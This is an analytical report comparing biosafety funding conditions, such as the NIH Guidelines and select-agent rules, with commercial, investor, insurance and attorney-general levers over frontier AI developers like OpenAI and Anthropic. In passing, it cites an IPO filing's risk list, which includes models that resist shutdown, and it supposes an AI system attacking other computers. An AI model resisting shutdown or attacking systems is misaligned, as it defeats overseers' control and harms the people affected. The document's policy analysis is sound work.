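The expert panel on AGI in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had a mainly commercial purpose, and the agreement did not require it to judge whether the AGI was safe. A finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, so Microsoft wanted someone other than OpenAI to decide. The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI without OpenAI, but limited its computing power if it used OpenAI's technology before the panel had confirmed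 AGI. Those limits seem to have protected OpenAI from a competitor using OpenAI's own inventions.

The revenue clause lasted about six months. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced another revision, under which Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a capped share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm, both take this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, although the companies had said in February that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged.

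Two companies can drop a safety term from their contract whenever both want to, even if other people rely on it. A university can't negotiate its way out of the NIH Guidelines, because it has nothing comparable to offer NIH. A safety term between companies would last longer if a third party, such as a regulator, had to approve its removal.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The FTC's staff obtained internal documents, running to September 2024, about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The published report blacks out trade secrets and often doesn't name the company that held a particular right.

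At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one cloud company exchanged employees with its partner developer, some could see details of model designs and testing methods, and one received weekly revenue figures. This information could provide early warning of a dangerous model, but the documents show companies using it to plan data centres, improve their own chips and catch up in building models.

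One term gave a cloud company some control over when a developer released its models. The developer could not launch a new model through its own service before the model was available on the company's cloud. A term that delayed a release until an outside test was complete would be no harder to write. The cloud company wanted the launch term so that its customers would not buy directly from the developer.

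The report cites press accounts that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so neither could demand safer conduct through a shareholder vote. Anthropic's filings before its public offering disclose some later terms. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's stake can't exceed 12%.

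| Term | Whose interest it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board | The public's |
| Safety guardrails on models after AGI | Possibly the public's, depending on what they are |
| Expert panel to verify AGI | Both companies' commercial rights |
| No earlier release outside the partner's cloud | The cloud company's sales |
| Promises to spend on the partner's cloud | The cloud company's sales |
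| Google's revenue targets | Google's return on its investment |
| Amazon's 12% limit | Probably Anthropic's independence |

Revenue targets can work against safety. If Anthropic held back a model for three months because of a worrying test result and therefore missed a target, it could lose funding as well as sales. An investor could avoid this by extending the deadline whenever an outside evaluator recommended a delay, though it would then wait longer for its return.

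Debt can have the same effect. The exhibits Rijo examined include $42 billion of notes, tied to Broadcom's chips, at 9% interest. The interest compounds instead of falling due in cash, so on the full amount it would add about $3.8 billion to the debt in the first year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default on its financing agreements.

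### The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI

In 2025 two public officials attached safety terms to a change in a frontier developer's financing. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity, and a nonprofit still controlled its business. Investors wanted ordinary shares in a conventional company. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

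State attorneys general supervise charities. Those of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it operated, could therefore have sued to stop the restructuring. That made *L* at least $20 billion. The officials supplied none of this money, but OpenAI needed their agreement to get it by the deadline.

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that idea under pressure from both attorneys general, who then spent months negotiating over a plan for a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI set out the conditions for letting it go ahead:

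- The nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the corporation but can attend all its board meetings.
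- OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a reduction in its own rights. California can hire experts to review the change and send OpenAI the bill.

These conditions come closer to NIH's than anything in the commercial agreements. The committee oversees safety in model development and deployment throughout OpenAI, whoever pays for the work. Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, saw the committee's power to halt releases and the duty to consider only the mission as "silver linings".

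But the committee belongs to OpenAI. Neither attorney general can stop a release, and the memorandum sets no test that a model must pass. All but two members of the nonprofit's board can also sit on the corporation's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

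The terms may also have required little change from OpenAI. According to the memorandum, the committee already had the power to halt releases, and its right to approve safety decisions was consistent with existing practice. So the attorneys general prevented OpenAI from weakening its safeguards, which was worth doing, but the deal gives little evidence of how much more a developer would have conceded.

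Attorneys general don't have this leverage over other developers. Anthropic was never a charity, so it didn't need an attorney general's permission to raise money from investors. Even at OpenAI, an ordinary sale of shares requires the 21 days' notice only if it changes who controls the company or another protected term.

### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI was still private in early December.

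Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist shutdown, and new models arriving too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate properly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the list covers the Pentagon dispute and Dario Amodei's reputation.

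American securities law gives a company good reason to be candid. If a prospectus contains a seriously misleading statement, buyers can sue to recover their losses, and a listed company must keep publishing accounts and major news. An investor who learned that Anthropic had hidden a dangerous incident would have a remedy if the share price fell. But these rules protect people who buy shares, so a developer can sell a risky model without breaking them as long as it has described the risk accurately.

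The warnings didn't deter buyers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, the shares rose more than 34% on their first day. Amodei promised that day to take as long as necessary to ensure Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to bend to "business or political pressure". The prospectus is more guarded, as the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He takes it to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does, because it expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

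New shareholders have little say in this. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, created to keep the company to its mission, choose four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The arrangement that protects a cautious management from impatient investors also protects a reckless one from investors who want more caution.

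Shareholders could still go to court, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and Delaware law lets them sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit. To sue, they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the offering price, 2% of Anthropic's outstanding shares would have cost about $22 billion, so the listing gave thousands of investors a right that very few had before. Winning would be hard, because courts accept an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest unless no sensible person would have approved it.

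### Why financiers might not want to slow a developer

Private investors, like a government that owned shares in a developer, usually profit when the developer releases good models sooner. They also have little reason to pay for protecting people outside the company, because limited liability caps their losses. Anthropic's shareholders would keep the profit if a model succeeded. If it instead caused $10 trillion of damage, they could lose their whole stake, about $2 trillion at the November valuation, and other people would bear the rest.

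Cloud companies that build competing models have a different conflict of interest. Anthropic relies on Google for chips and computing, while its Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Its prospectus, as reported by NDTV Profit, warns that cloud companies might favour their own products in pricing or access to computing. If Google refused to run a new Claude model because of a safety concern, Anthropic's customers could reasonably suspect Google of helping Gemini. A cloud company would be more credible if its contract left that judgement to an outside evaluator.

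Anthropic also buys computing from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the cost at up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. SpaceX would need a very good reason to suspend a customer of that size.

Investors often give a developer billions of dollars, and the developer spends much of it on the investor's computers. At the offering price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion. If Amazon suspended Anthropic's service and the shares fell by a fifth, Amazon would lose over $20 billion on paper. The suspension would also put at risk a contract worth an average of $11 billion a year.

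Losing the contract would matter less when computing is scarce, so a provider with customers waiting can be firmer than one with idle data centres. According to internal documents that one cloud company gave the FTC's staff, the company could sell the capacity to others or use it itself if its partner defaulted.

A developer can also change provider. OpenAI freed itself to use other clouds and planned to buy two gigawatts of computing based on Amazon's Trainium chips, as part of a deal in which Amazon would invest $50 billion. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the deal but took no legal action. If even a partner with exclusive rights does not block such a deal, a cloud company that imposed safety terms by itself might lose business.

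Switching cloud companies takes time, though. The FTC report describes contractual and technical barriers, since a developer may have promised to keep spending and its software may suit one company's chips. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Earlier accounts of the prospectus gave $518 billion for infrastructure, probably because they counted fewer kinds of commitment. Anthropic couldn't replace all that computing in a week. A cloud company could therefore enforce a modest safety term fairly easily, but a developer might leave over a term that delayed every major release.

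If all the big cloud companies adopted the same terms, a developer could not avoid those terms by switching between them. But the companies would then run the same antitrust risk as the Accord's signatories.

No investor or cloud company delayed a frontier model on safety grounds in any of the episodes described above. Such delays may have happened privately, because a funder and a developer would both have reasons to settle the matter quietly. But that possibility is not enough evidence to rely on investors and cloud companies to enforce safety terms, especially since Microsoft bypassed the one joint safety board in this account.

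### Liability, reputation and insurance

Defenders of private enforcement can reply that financiers will care about safety once accidents become expensive, which could happen through lawsuits. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A court would have to decide whether people can recover damages for a danger before it has hurt them. But people hurt in a serious accident would have a much easier claim against the company whose model caused it, and a cloud company that had sold access to the model might have to defend itself too.

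Reputation also gives Amazon a commercial reason to care about the safety of every model it sells. Banks and hospitals won't want to buy an AI system that has just attacked someone else's computers, and a safety failure at one developer could reduce demand for every developer's models. This incentive is strongest for embarrassing failures that customers notice quickly, and much weaker for a rare disaster that a model might cause years later.

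Insurers have more reason than shareholders to worry about rare disasters, because they collect a limited premium and can face a very large claim. They can inspect a customer and charge more if it is careless. Since the 1860s, American insurers have sent engineers to inspect steam boilers before agreeing to cover them. An insurer could likewise require an AI developer to pass an outside safety audit, and raise the premium or withdraw cover if the developer failed.

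For now, insurers are more inclined to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. An exclusion makes a developer pay for its own accidents, which gives it some reason to be careful, but it also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the developer.

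In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was lower. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion, five times the reported maximum, to settle a single copyright case. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it may not be able to insure itself adequately, according to CBS News. A developer that can raise more than $100 billion in a week can pay most ordinary claims itself, so it would lose little if an insurer refused to cover it.

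Insurers would have much more leverage if developers needed insurance to operate. Federal law has required nuclear power plants to carry insurance since 1957. But private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, so Congress capped plant owners' liability and promised government money for part of the remaining damage.

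## Whether funding conditions worked in biology, and where they stopped

Funding conditions in biology could be said to have worked if institutions followed the rules, if the government punished those that didn't, or if laboratories became safer. The evidence is mixed on compliance, thin on punishment, and almost nonexistent on safety. Yet people looking for an AI equivalent of research grants usually assume that the conditions worked.

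### Whether institutions followed the rules

Nearly every American research university has an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), because nearly all of them take NIH money. The funding condition has worked very well in that narrow sense. Known breaches were also rare in the early years. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 history written for a federal bioethics commission, counts only two violations of the NIH Guidelines in federally funded research.

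In early 1977, two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned rat genes using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. NIH's advisory committee had approved the plasmid, but NIH's director had not yet certified it, and at least one of the researchers apparently didn't know the difference between approval and certification. He later destroyed his bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The public found out that September from a reporter at *Science*.

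The number of known breaches depends on how hard anyone looks. In December 1977 NIH discovered that it had no safety agreement on file for Charles Thomas's recombinant DNA work at Harvard Medical School. *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977) reports that NIH found this out only because the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had asked it to investigate him. Thomas turned out to have followed the safety rules, but outsiders brought both cases to light.

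In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a small bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, asked 390 IBCs for their meeting minutes, which the Guidelines required them to release. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that many universities refused and that some didn't seem to have an active committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, which did a lot of research on potential biological weapons, had no record of its committee ever meeting. The Sunshine Project eventually surveyed 439 committees and rated public oversight "adequate" at fewer than 5% of them, according to UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*.

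Hammond's project set that standard itself, and a committee that keeps poor minutes can still review experiments carefully. The committees and NIH replied that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines, according to a press report reproduced in GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005). That is a plausible excuse for one university, but it is less reassuring about a system that had been running for almost thirty years.

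Other researchers surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many of the committees that replied did not train their members, and many approved research without full committee input, both of which broke NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the committee. Committees that chose to reply reported these failings themselves, so those that did not reply may have been worse.

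NIH also did not always receive reports of patient deaths. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) describes newspaper disclosures that at least six gene therapy patients had died without NIH being told. Patients in such trials were often already very ill, so the treatment may not have caused these deaths, but NIH couldn't judge that without the reports.

Some biosafety professionals think the system works better than this suggests. Barbara Johnson, a consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that weak programmes were rare in her experience, because institutions have too much to lose. But in October 2021 Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes, and six weeks later none had supplied them. The 2025 rule that makes institutions post their minutes online should fix that failure.

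### Whether the government punished violations

Martin Cline's case is the clearest example of NIH cutting off money for a breach of the Guidelines. Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by putting new genes into patients' cells. In 1980 he tried this on one patient in Israel and one in Italy. UCLA's human-subjects committee had been considering a similar proposal for a year, and later rejected it because the committee wanted more experiments in mice first. The Israeli review committee had asked whether the work involved recombinant DNA. Cline used recombinant DNA anyway and told the Israeli doctors afterwards.

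NIH withheld $162,283 in continuing funds for one of Cline's grants. It also required him to get its approval before doing any more recombinant DNA work covered by the Guidelines, and sent its findings to the people who would review his future applications. The Departmental Appeals Board upheld all of this on appeal in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). Cook-Deegan writes that Cline had several grants terminated early, but the Board's decision records one withheld grant and conditions on the others.

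The decision also shows that the rules' institution-wide reach worked as intended. Cline had paid for the experiments partly with NIH money and partly with non-federal money from UCLA. The grant he lost was for gene transfer in mice, and NIH had not yet awarded it when he treated the patients. NIH could still take it away because his institution had accepted the rules.

Enforcement was less consistent in other early cases. NIH held back Thomas's recombinant DNA funding for five months over a missing document, although he had followed the safety rules. Researchers at UCSF did break them, but the investigations ended in "no further action".

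A milder NIH sanction achieved more at Virginia Tech. Around 2007, NIH decided that the university's committee wasn't working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. Zach Adelman, a geneticist who later chaired the committee, told Undark that researchers there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". He found the job gruelling, and sometimes had to tell senior colleagues that their work fell short while he was seeking tenure. But he became convinced that a committee can be effective if it has a determined chair and the university's support.

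No other clear case of NIH ending a grant for a breach of the Guidelines seems to be public. NIH may have settled some privately, since it deals with most problems by writing to the institution. It also doesn't look for many breaches. An old NIH notice, *rDNA Compliance Reminder*, announced a round of site visits, but Jessica Tucker, a senior official, told Undark in 2022 that NIH does not audit IBCs "because that isn't really our role as a funder".

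In the compliance test, this makes *p* very small. If a university has $50 million in relevant grants and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing them, its expected loss is $50,000, less than a biosafety officer's salary. Universities that spend far more than that on biosafety must have other reasons for doing so, or must fear the penalty more than its past use justifies.

### EcoHealth Alliance

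EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied viruses in wild animals, received the heaviest recent penalty. In 2014 NIH gave it a grant to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China to do some of the work. In 2016 NIH added a special condition. If any of the hybrid viruses grew more than ten times as well as the strain they came from, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments and tell NIH.

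The *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes what followed. EcoHealth's progress report for the year to May 2019 was due that September, but EcoHealth did not submit it until August 2021. The report described an experiment that may have exceeded the growth limit. EcoHealth replied that it had already reported the same experiment a year earlier. NIH's experts thought the two reports probably described different experiments, and asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks to settle the question. NIH never received them, and EcoHealth's contract with the laboratory did not include the required right of access to them.

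EcoHealth also claimed that NIH's computer system had locked it out when it tried to file the report. NIH's logs showed that EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days in that period.

HHS suspended EcoHealth from all federal funding on 15 May 2024, when the nonprofit had three active NIH grants. In January 2025 HHS barred EcoHealth for five years, counted from the suspension, although such bans usually last no more than three. It also barred the nonprofit's president, Peter Daszak, for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025).

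The penalty was severe, but it came more than four and a half years after the missed deadline. By then there had been a pandemic, a long congressional investigation, and an audit that criticised both NIH and EcoHealth for poor monitoring. A late report about an obscure virus would not normally attract so much attention. The penalty also concerned reporting and honesty. HHS did not find that EcoHealth's research had caused the pandemic, and Democrats on the investigating committee said in the title of their own report that it hadn't.

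EcoHealth reacted to the sanction by hiring lawyers, dismissing Daszak, appointing an independent monitor and offering to sign a compliance agreement. When HHS proposed in July 2023 to bar the Wuhan institute, the institute didn't reply, and HHS barred it for ten years, a longer ban than EcoHealth's. EcoHealth depended on American grants, whereas the Chinese government backed the institute, so the same sanction had a large *L* for EcoHealth and a small *L* for the institute. A frontier AI developer's finances look much more like the institute's.

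### Whether laboratories became safer

To find out whether funding conditions worked, a researcher would want to compare accident rates for similar experiments at institutions with and without NIH funding. Nobody has these rates, because institutions without the funding don't have to report accidents to NIH. In the mid-2000s the government did not publish a full list of high-containment laboratories, and the Sunshine Project said that agencies had asked to use its own list.

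In the fifty years since the first Guidelines, nobody has shown that a recombinant organism from an American laboratory caused an outbreak. The rules may deserve some credit. But the experiments also turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared, so there might have been no outbreak even without the rules.

Complying with the rules can even make an experiment riskier. The UCSF researcher repeated his experiment with a certified plasmid to obey the rules, which made it slightly riskier because the original plasmid, which NIH had not yet certified, was technically safer. NIH certified the original that July. This episode is a good reason not to treat the number of breaches as a measure of danger, though it would be unfair to judge the whole system by it, since NIH was still gathering evidence on the plasmid's safety.

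The best evidence that IBCs help comes from observing their meetings. At a Columbia University meeting that Undark attended, a community member questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS viruses had adequate procedures to keep the two from mixing. Such a question could plausibly prevent an accident, but it is impossible to count the accidents that committees have prevented this way.

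### The bills that would have covered industry

In March 1977 Congress had two bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and 14 more followed over the next few years. According to Cook-Deegan, people assumed that a law would pass, so they were arguing about what it would say. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent commission to regulate genetic engineering. The main House bills would have extended NIH's standards to private laboratories.

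The major scientific organisations campaigned against Kennedy's bill, and he withdrew his support for it in September 1977. New experiments had suggested that the risks were smaller than people had thought. Members of Congress also disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. By the end of 1978 the House bills had failed too, and the issue no longer seemed urgent.

Scientists had a self-interested reason to oppose regulation, but they were largely right about the size of the risk. A statute passed in 1977 might have kept in force precautions that NIH dropped within five years. But by not passing one, the government gave up the chance to create a regulator that could later have covered private work on truly dangerous organisms.

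In January 1980 NIH added to the Guidelines a voluntary scheme for companies. A company could register its own IBC and ask NIH to review its projects, and NIH promised to protect its trade secrets. If the company then ignored the rules, NIH had no grant to withhold and could do little more than withdraw its approval. By 1987 there were enough company committees for GAO, Congress's auditor, to survey them alongside the public ones in *Role of Biosafety Committees*.

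### The Cambridge ordinance

Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated the research locally, which Congress had failed to do nationally. In 1976 Harvard was planning a new virus and genetics laboratory there, and the city council held a packed hearing on it. Councillor David Clem objected that NIH had "a vested interest" because it funded and encouraged the research it was supposed to control.

The council imposed a moratorium, then replaced it in February 1977 with an ordinance that made the NIH Guidelines, along with some extra precautions, binding on everyone in the city who did recombinant DNA research. The city could fine violators $200 a day and could close their laboratories. The fine was trivial even then, but closure was a serious threat, especially to a company with only one laboratory.

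The ordinance took its technical standards from NIH, so the city council didn't need to work out how each microbe should be contained. It added the legal force that NIH lacked. Few other cities followed, but Cambridge and Boston still require anyone doing recombinant DNA research to have an IBC, whether or not they have NIH funding.

The rules didn't drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, set up in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city now has one of the world's largest concentrations of such companies. They came mainly for Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, not because of the ordinance. But they evidently found the ordinance tolerable, and some may have preferred clear rules to another fight with the council.

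### Why companies followed rules they could ignore

Many companies elsewhere followed the Guidelines too. Nobody seems to have measured their motives, but several are easy to identify.

Companies knew that Congress might return to the subject after a scandal, and that if an accident hurt someone, a court might ask why they had ignored precautions that every university used. Many of them worked with university scientists, who were bound by the Guidelines and expected companies to follow them. A company that wanted to sell a drug also needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has legal power over medicines regardless of who pays for the research. After a patient died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, the FDA halted the University of Pennsylvania's gene therapy trials.

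A breach could also cause trouble later in patent litigation. The University of California sued the drug company Eli Lilly over a patent that came from UCSF's work on the rat insulin gene. In 1995 a judge ruled against the university, partly because he found that it had misled the patent office about which plasmid it had used. An appeals court rejected that finding in 1997, though the university still lost the main patent dispute on other grounds. NIH had taken no action over the plasmid, but the university spent years in court defending its account of which one it had used.

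Complying with the rules also often cost a company little, and the cost fell as NIH relaxed them. By the early 1980s, NIH had exempted most routine experiments. This may be the most important difference from AI. A safety test that delays a frontier model by a month can cost its developer billions of dollars in sales, and no American agency has to approve the model before release. So voluntary compliance in biotechnology is weak evidence that companies would accept an expensive rule.

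### Privately funded pathogen research now

There is no official count of how much American pathogen research is private, but the survey in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* gives a partial picture. In it, 43% of respondents at public institutions said their workplace did research covered by the 2014 dual-use policy, compared with 27% at private nonprofit institutions and 18% at for-profit companies.

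Of the 123 respondents who reported such research, 9 (about 7%) worked for companies. Another 25 (about 20%) worked for private nonprofits, many of which probably take federal money. The 7% is a poor guide to companies' share of the work, because the survey counted people rather than experiments and because companies have less reason to apply the government's label to work that the policy doesn't cover. Still, the survey suggests that grant conditions can apply to most of this research, but not to a meaningful part of it.

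A few private projects have been alarming. The company Tonix paid scientists in Canada to build horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order pieces of DNA. Tonix said it wanted a better smallpox vaccine, but critics feared that the method would help someone recreate smallpox. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* argues that the company's reasons were weaker than they appeared, and objects that Tonix sponsored the work without any oversight of how others might misuse it.

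It can be hard to tell whether a project is privately funded. Boston University said that its 2022 experiment with a hybrid COVID-19 virus had no federal funding, but the first version of the paper acknowledged NIH grants. The university said those grants had supported tools and methods used in the study, not the experiments themselves. NIH officials said they would have liked to discuss the work beforehand. A rule that depends on who paid is likely to cause disputes like this, since almost any university laboratory has used federal money for something.

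The university's IBC had approved the experiment, though, and so had the Boston Public Health Commission, because the city requires independent approval for all research at the two highest containment levels. Press coverage often left out that the hybrid virus was less deadly to the mice than the original 2020 strain, which killed all of them. Boston's rule worked because the city could apply it without first settling who had funded the research.

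The laboratory in Reedley, California, had no such supervision. In December 2022 a city code officer noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside, a company that sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests was keeping about 1,000 mice and a large collection of vials. Federal health officials listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents based on the labels, including HIV and the malaria parasite. A House committee later criticised them for not testing the samples. Prosecutors charged the man who ran the business with offences involving the test kits, such as selling them without FDA approval, but not with keeping pathogens there.

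Reedley seems to have been more a badly run test-kit business than a research laboratory, so it is weak evidence of how serious biotechnology companies behave. But it had no NIH grant and no registered IBC, and the government found it because an official noticed a hose.

Withdrawing public money can widen this gap. In 1980 the government let a review board lapse whose approval it needed to fund research on in vitro fertilisation. The research continued in private clinics. Cook-Deegan quotes a 1988 finding by Congress's technology office that the funding stop had removed "the most direct line of authority" the government had over the field. The 2026 ban on funding dangerous pathogen research risks the same loss of authority, at least over scientists who can find private money and don't work at a federally funded institution.

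Congress has not extended these conditions to privately funded research. The Risky Research Review Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would create a national board to review dangerous life-science research, but according to the Congressional Research Service the board would review proposals for federal funding. A company using its own money could ignore the board even if the bill passed. The bill will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

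### Two rules that apply whoever pays

The United States already has one strong biosafety law that applies regardless of funding. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress required anyone who keeps certain dangerous pathogens or toxins, known as select agents, to register with the government. Staff need a federal security check, and inspectors visit the laboratories. Keeping a select agent without registering can lead to prison.

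In 1978, while Congress was abandoning its bills, Britain introduced regulations under its workplace safety law that required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify the authorities. Universities, companies and hobbyists all have to follow the current version, which dates from 2014.

| | NIH Guidelines | US select agent regulations | British genetic modification regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
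| Who must comply | Institutions with relevant NIH funding | Anyone with a listed agent or toxin | Anyone doing contained genetic modification work |
| Before work starts | Usually approval by the institution's own committee | Registration and security checks | Notice to the regulator, and its consent for the riskiest work |
| Routine government inspection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main penalties | Loss of grants, or a requirement for NIH's prior approval | Suspension, fines, prison | Orders to stop work, fines, prison |

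The select agent rules are much stronger than the Guidelines, as a case at Texas A&M University showed. In 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, from a select agent, and the university failed to report it. Even with inspectors and legal penalties, the government learned of the infection from an outsider, Hammond, who found out through a records request the next year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the programme for human diseases, then stopped all the university's select agent research for about a year. The university also paid $1 million, about six times what NIH had withheld from Cline, without adjusting for inflation.

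The main weakness of the select agent rules is that they rely on a list. Boston University's hybrid virus wasn't on it, and officials did not identify any select agents at Reedley. The British rules instead regulate activities, which they sort into four classes by risk, so a newly created organism needs an assessment even if it isn't on a list. But these rules cover only genetic modification, and Britain regulates work with natural pathogens separately.

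Neither kind of law has prevented every accident. An American army laboratory registered to hold anthrax sent live samples to other laboratories by mistake for about a decade, until 2015. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British site shared by a publicly funded institute and a private vaccine company, probably through leaking drains, and infected nearby farms. Both organisations needed a government licence to handle the virus.

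The department that licensed the British site was also one of the institute's main customers. A review that year recommended moving inspections to the independent workplace safety regulator, and the government accepted. Councillor Clem had objected to a similar conflict of interest at NIH in 1976, and the objection still applies.

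## How much an AI developer would lose by refusing a condition

A large research university almost always does better to accept a federal safety condition. Suppose, using invented figures, that it receives $700 million a year in federal life-science money and spends $5 million a year on the committees, safety staff and training that the condition requires. If it refused the condition, it would lose $700 million a year to save $5 million.

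It could also take the money and ignore the rules. Under the July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research, it could then lose up to five years of federal life-science funding, or $3.5 billion. Even if it put the chance of this penalty at 1%, its expected loss would be $35 million, which is more than complying would cost.

For an AI developer, by contrast, government money can be a small share of revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which is about $68 billion at an annual rate. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about 26 hours of revenue at that rate. If the government offered Anthropic $200 million on condition that it test its next model for longer, and the delay cost it 5% of one month's revenue, Anthropic would lose about $283 million by complying and $200 million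 by refusing.

| Illustration | University ignores the rules for a year | University turns down a year's money | Developer turns down the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | $3.5 billion | $700 million | $200 million |
| Chance of losing it | 1% | Certain | Certain |
| Expected loss | $35 million | $700 million | $200 million |
| Cost of complying | $5 million | $5 million | $283 million |
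| Cheaper choice | Comply | Accept the money | Refuse |

The developer would lose $200 million by refusing, compared with $35 million for the university that ignores the rules. It still refuses because complying would cost it more than fifty times what it would cost the university. Government could therefore gain leverage by making its conditions cheaper to meet, as well as by offering more money. If a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours cost the developer $2 million a year, a $200 million contract would easily be enough to get it to agree.

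### Assumptions that would reverse the result

Whether the university would save money by ignoring the rules depends mostly on the chance of punishment. It would if that chance were below about one in 700. NIH has so rarely cut off a grant for a breach of its Guidelines that a cynical university might well guess that the chance is lower than that. It would then have a financial reason to sign up to the rules, but not to follow them carefully.

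Modest changes in the assumptions could reverse the developer's result. The contract would be worth more to Anthropic than any delay that cost less than 3.5% of a month's revenue. For OpenAI, whose sales EconoTimes puts at about $50 billion a year, losing 5% of a month's revenue would cost $208 million, almost exactly the value of the contract. A delay would also cost less if customers waited for the model instead of going to a competitor. But if the condition applied to every model and Anthropic released four during the contract, the delays would cost it about $1.1 billion.

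As a developer's revenue grows, a contract of fixed value gives it less reason to accept a condition. Anthropic's revenue rose by around 47% between the second and third quarters, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). When a company's revenue doubles, a month's delay costs it twice as much, while the contract is worth the same. Measuring profit instead of revenue would change little, since it would reduce both the loss from delay and the value of the contract.

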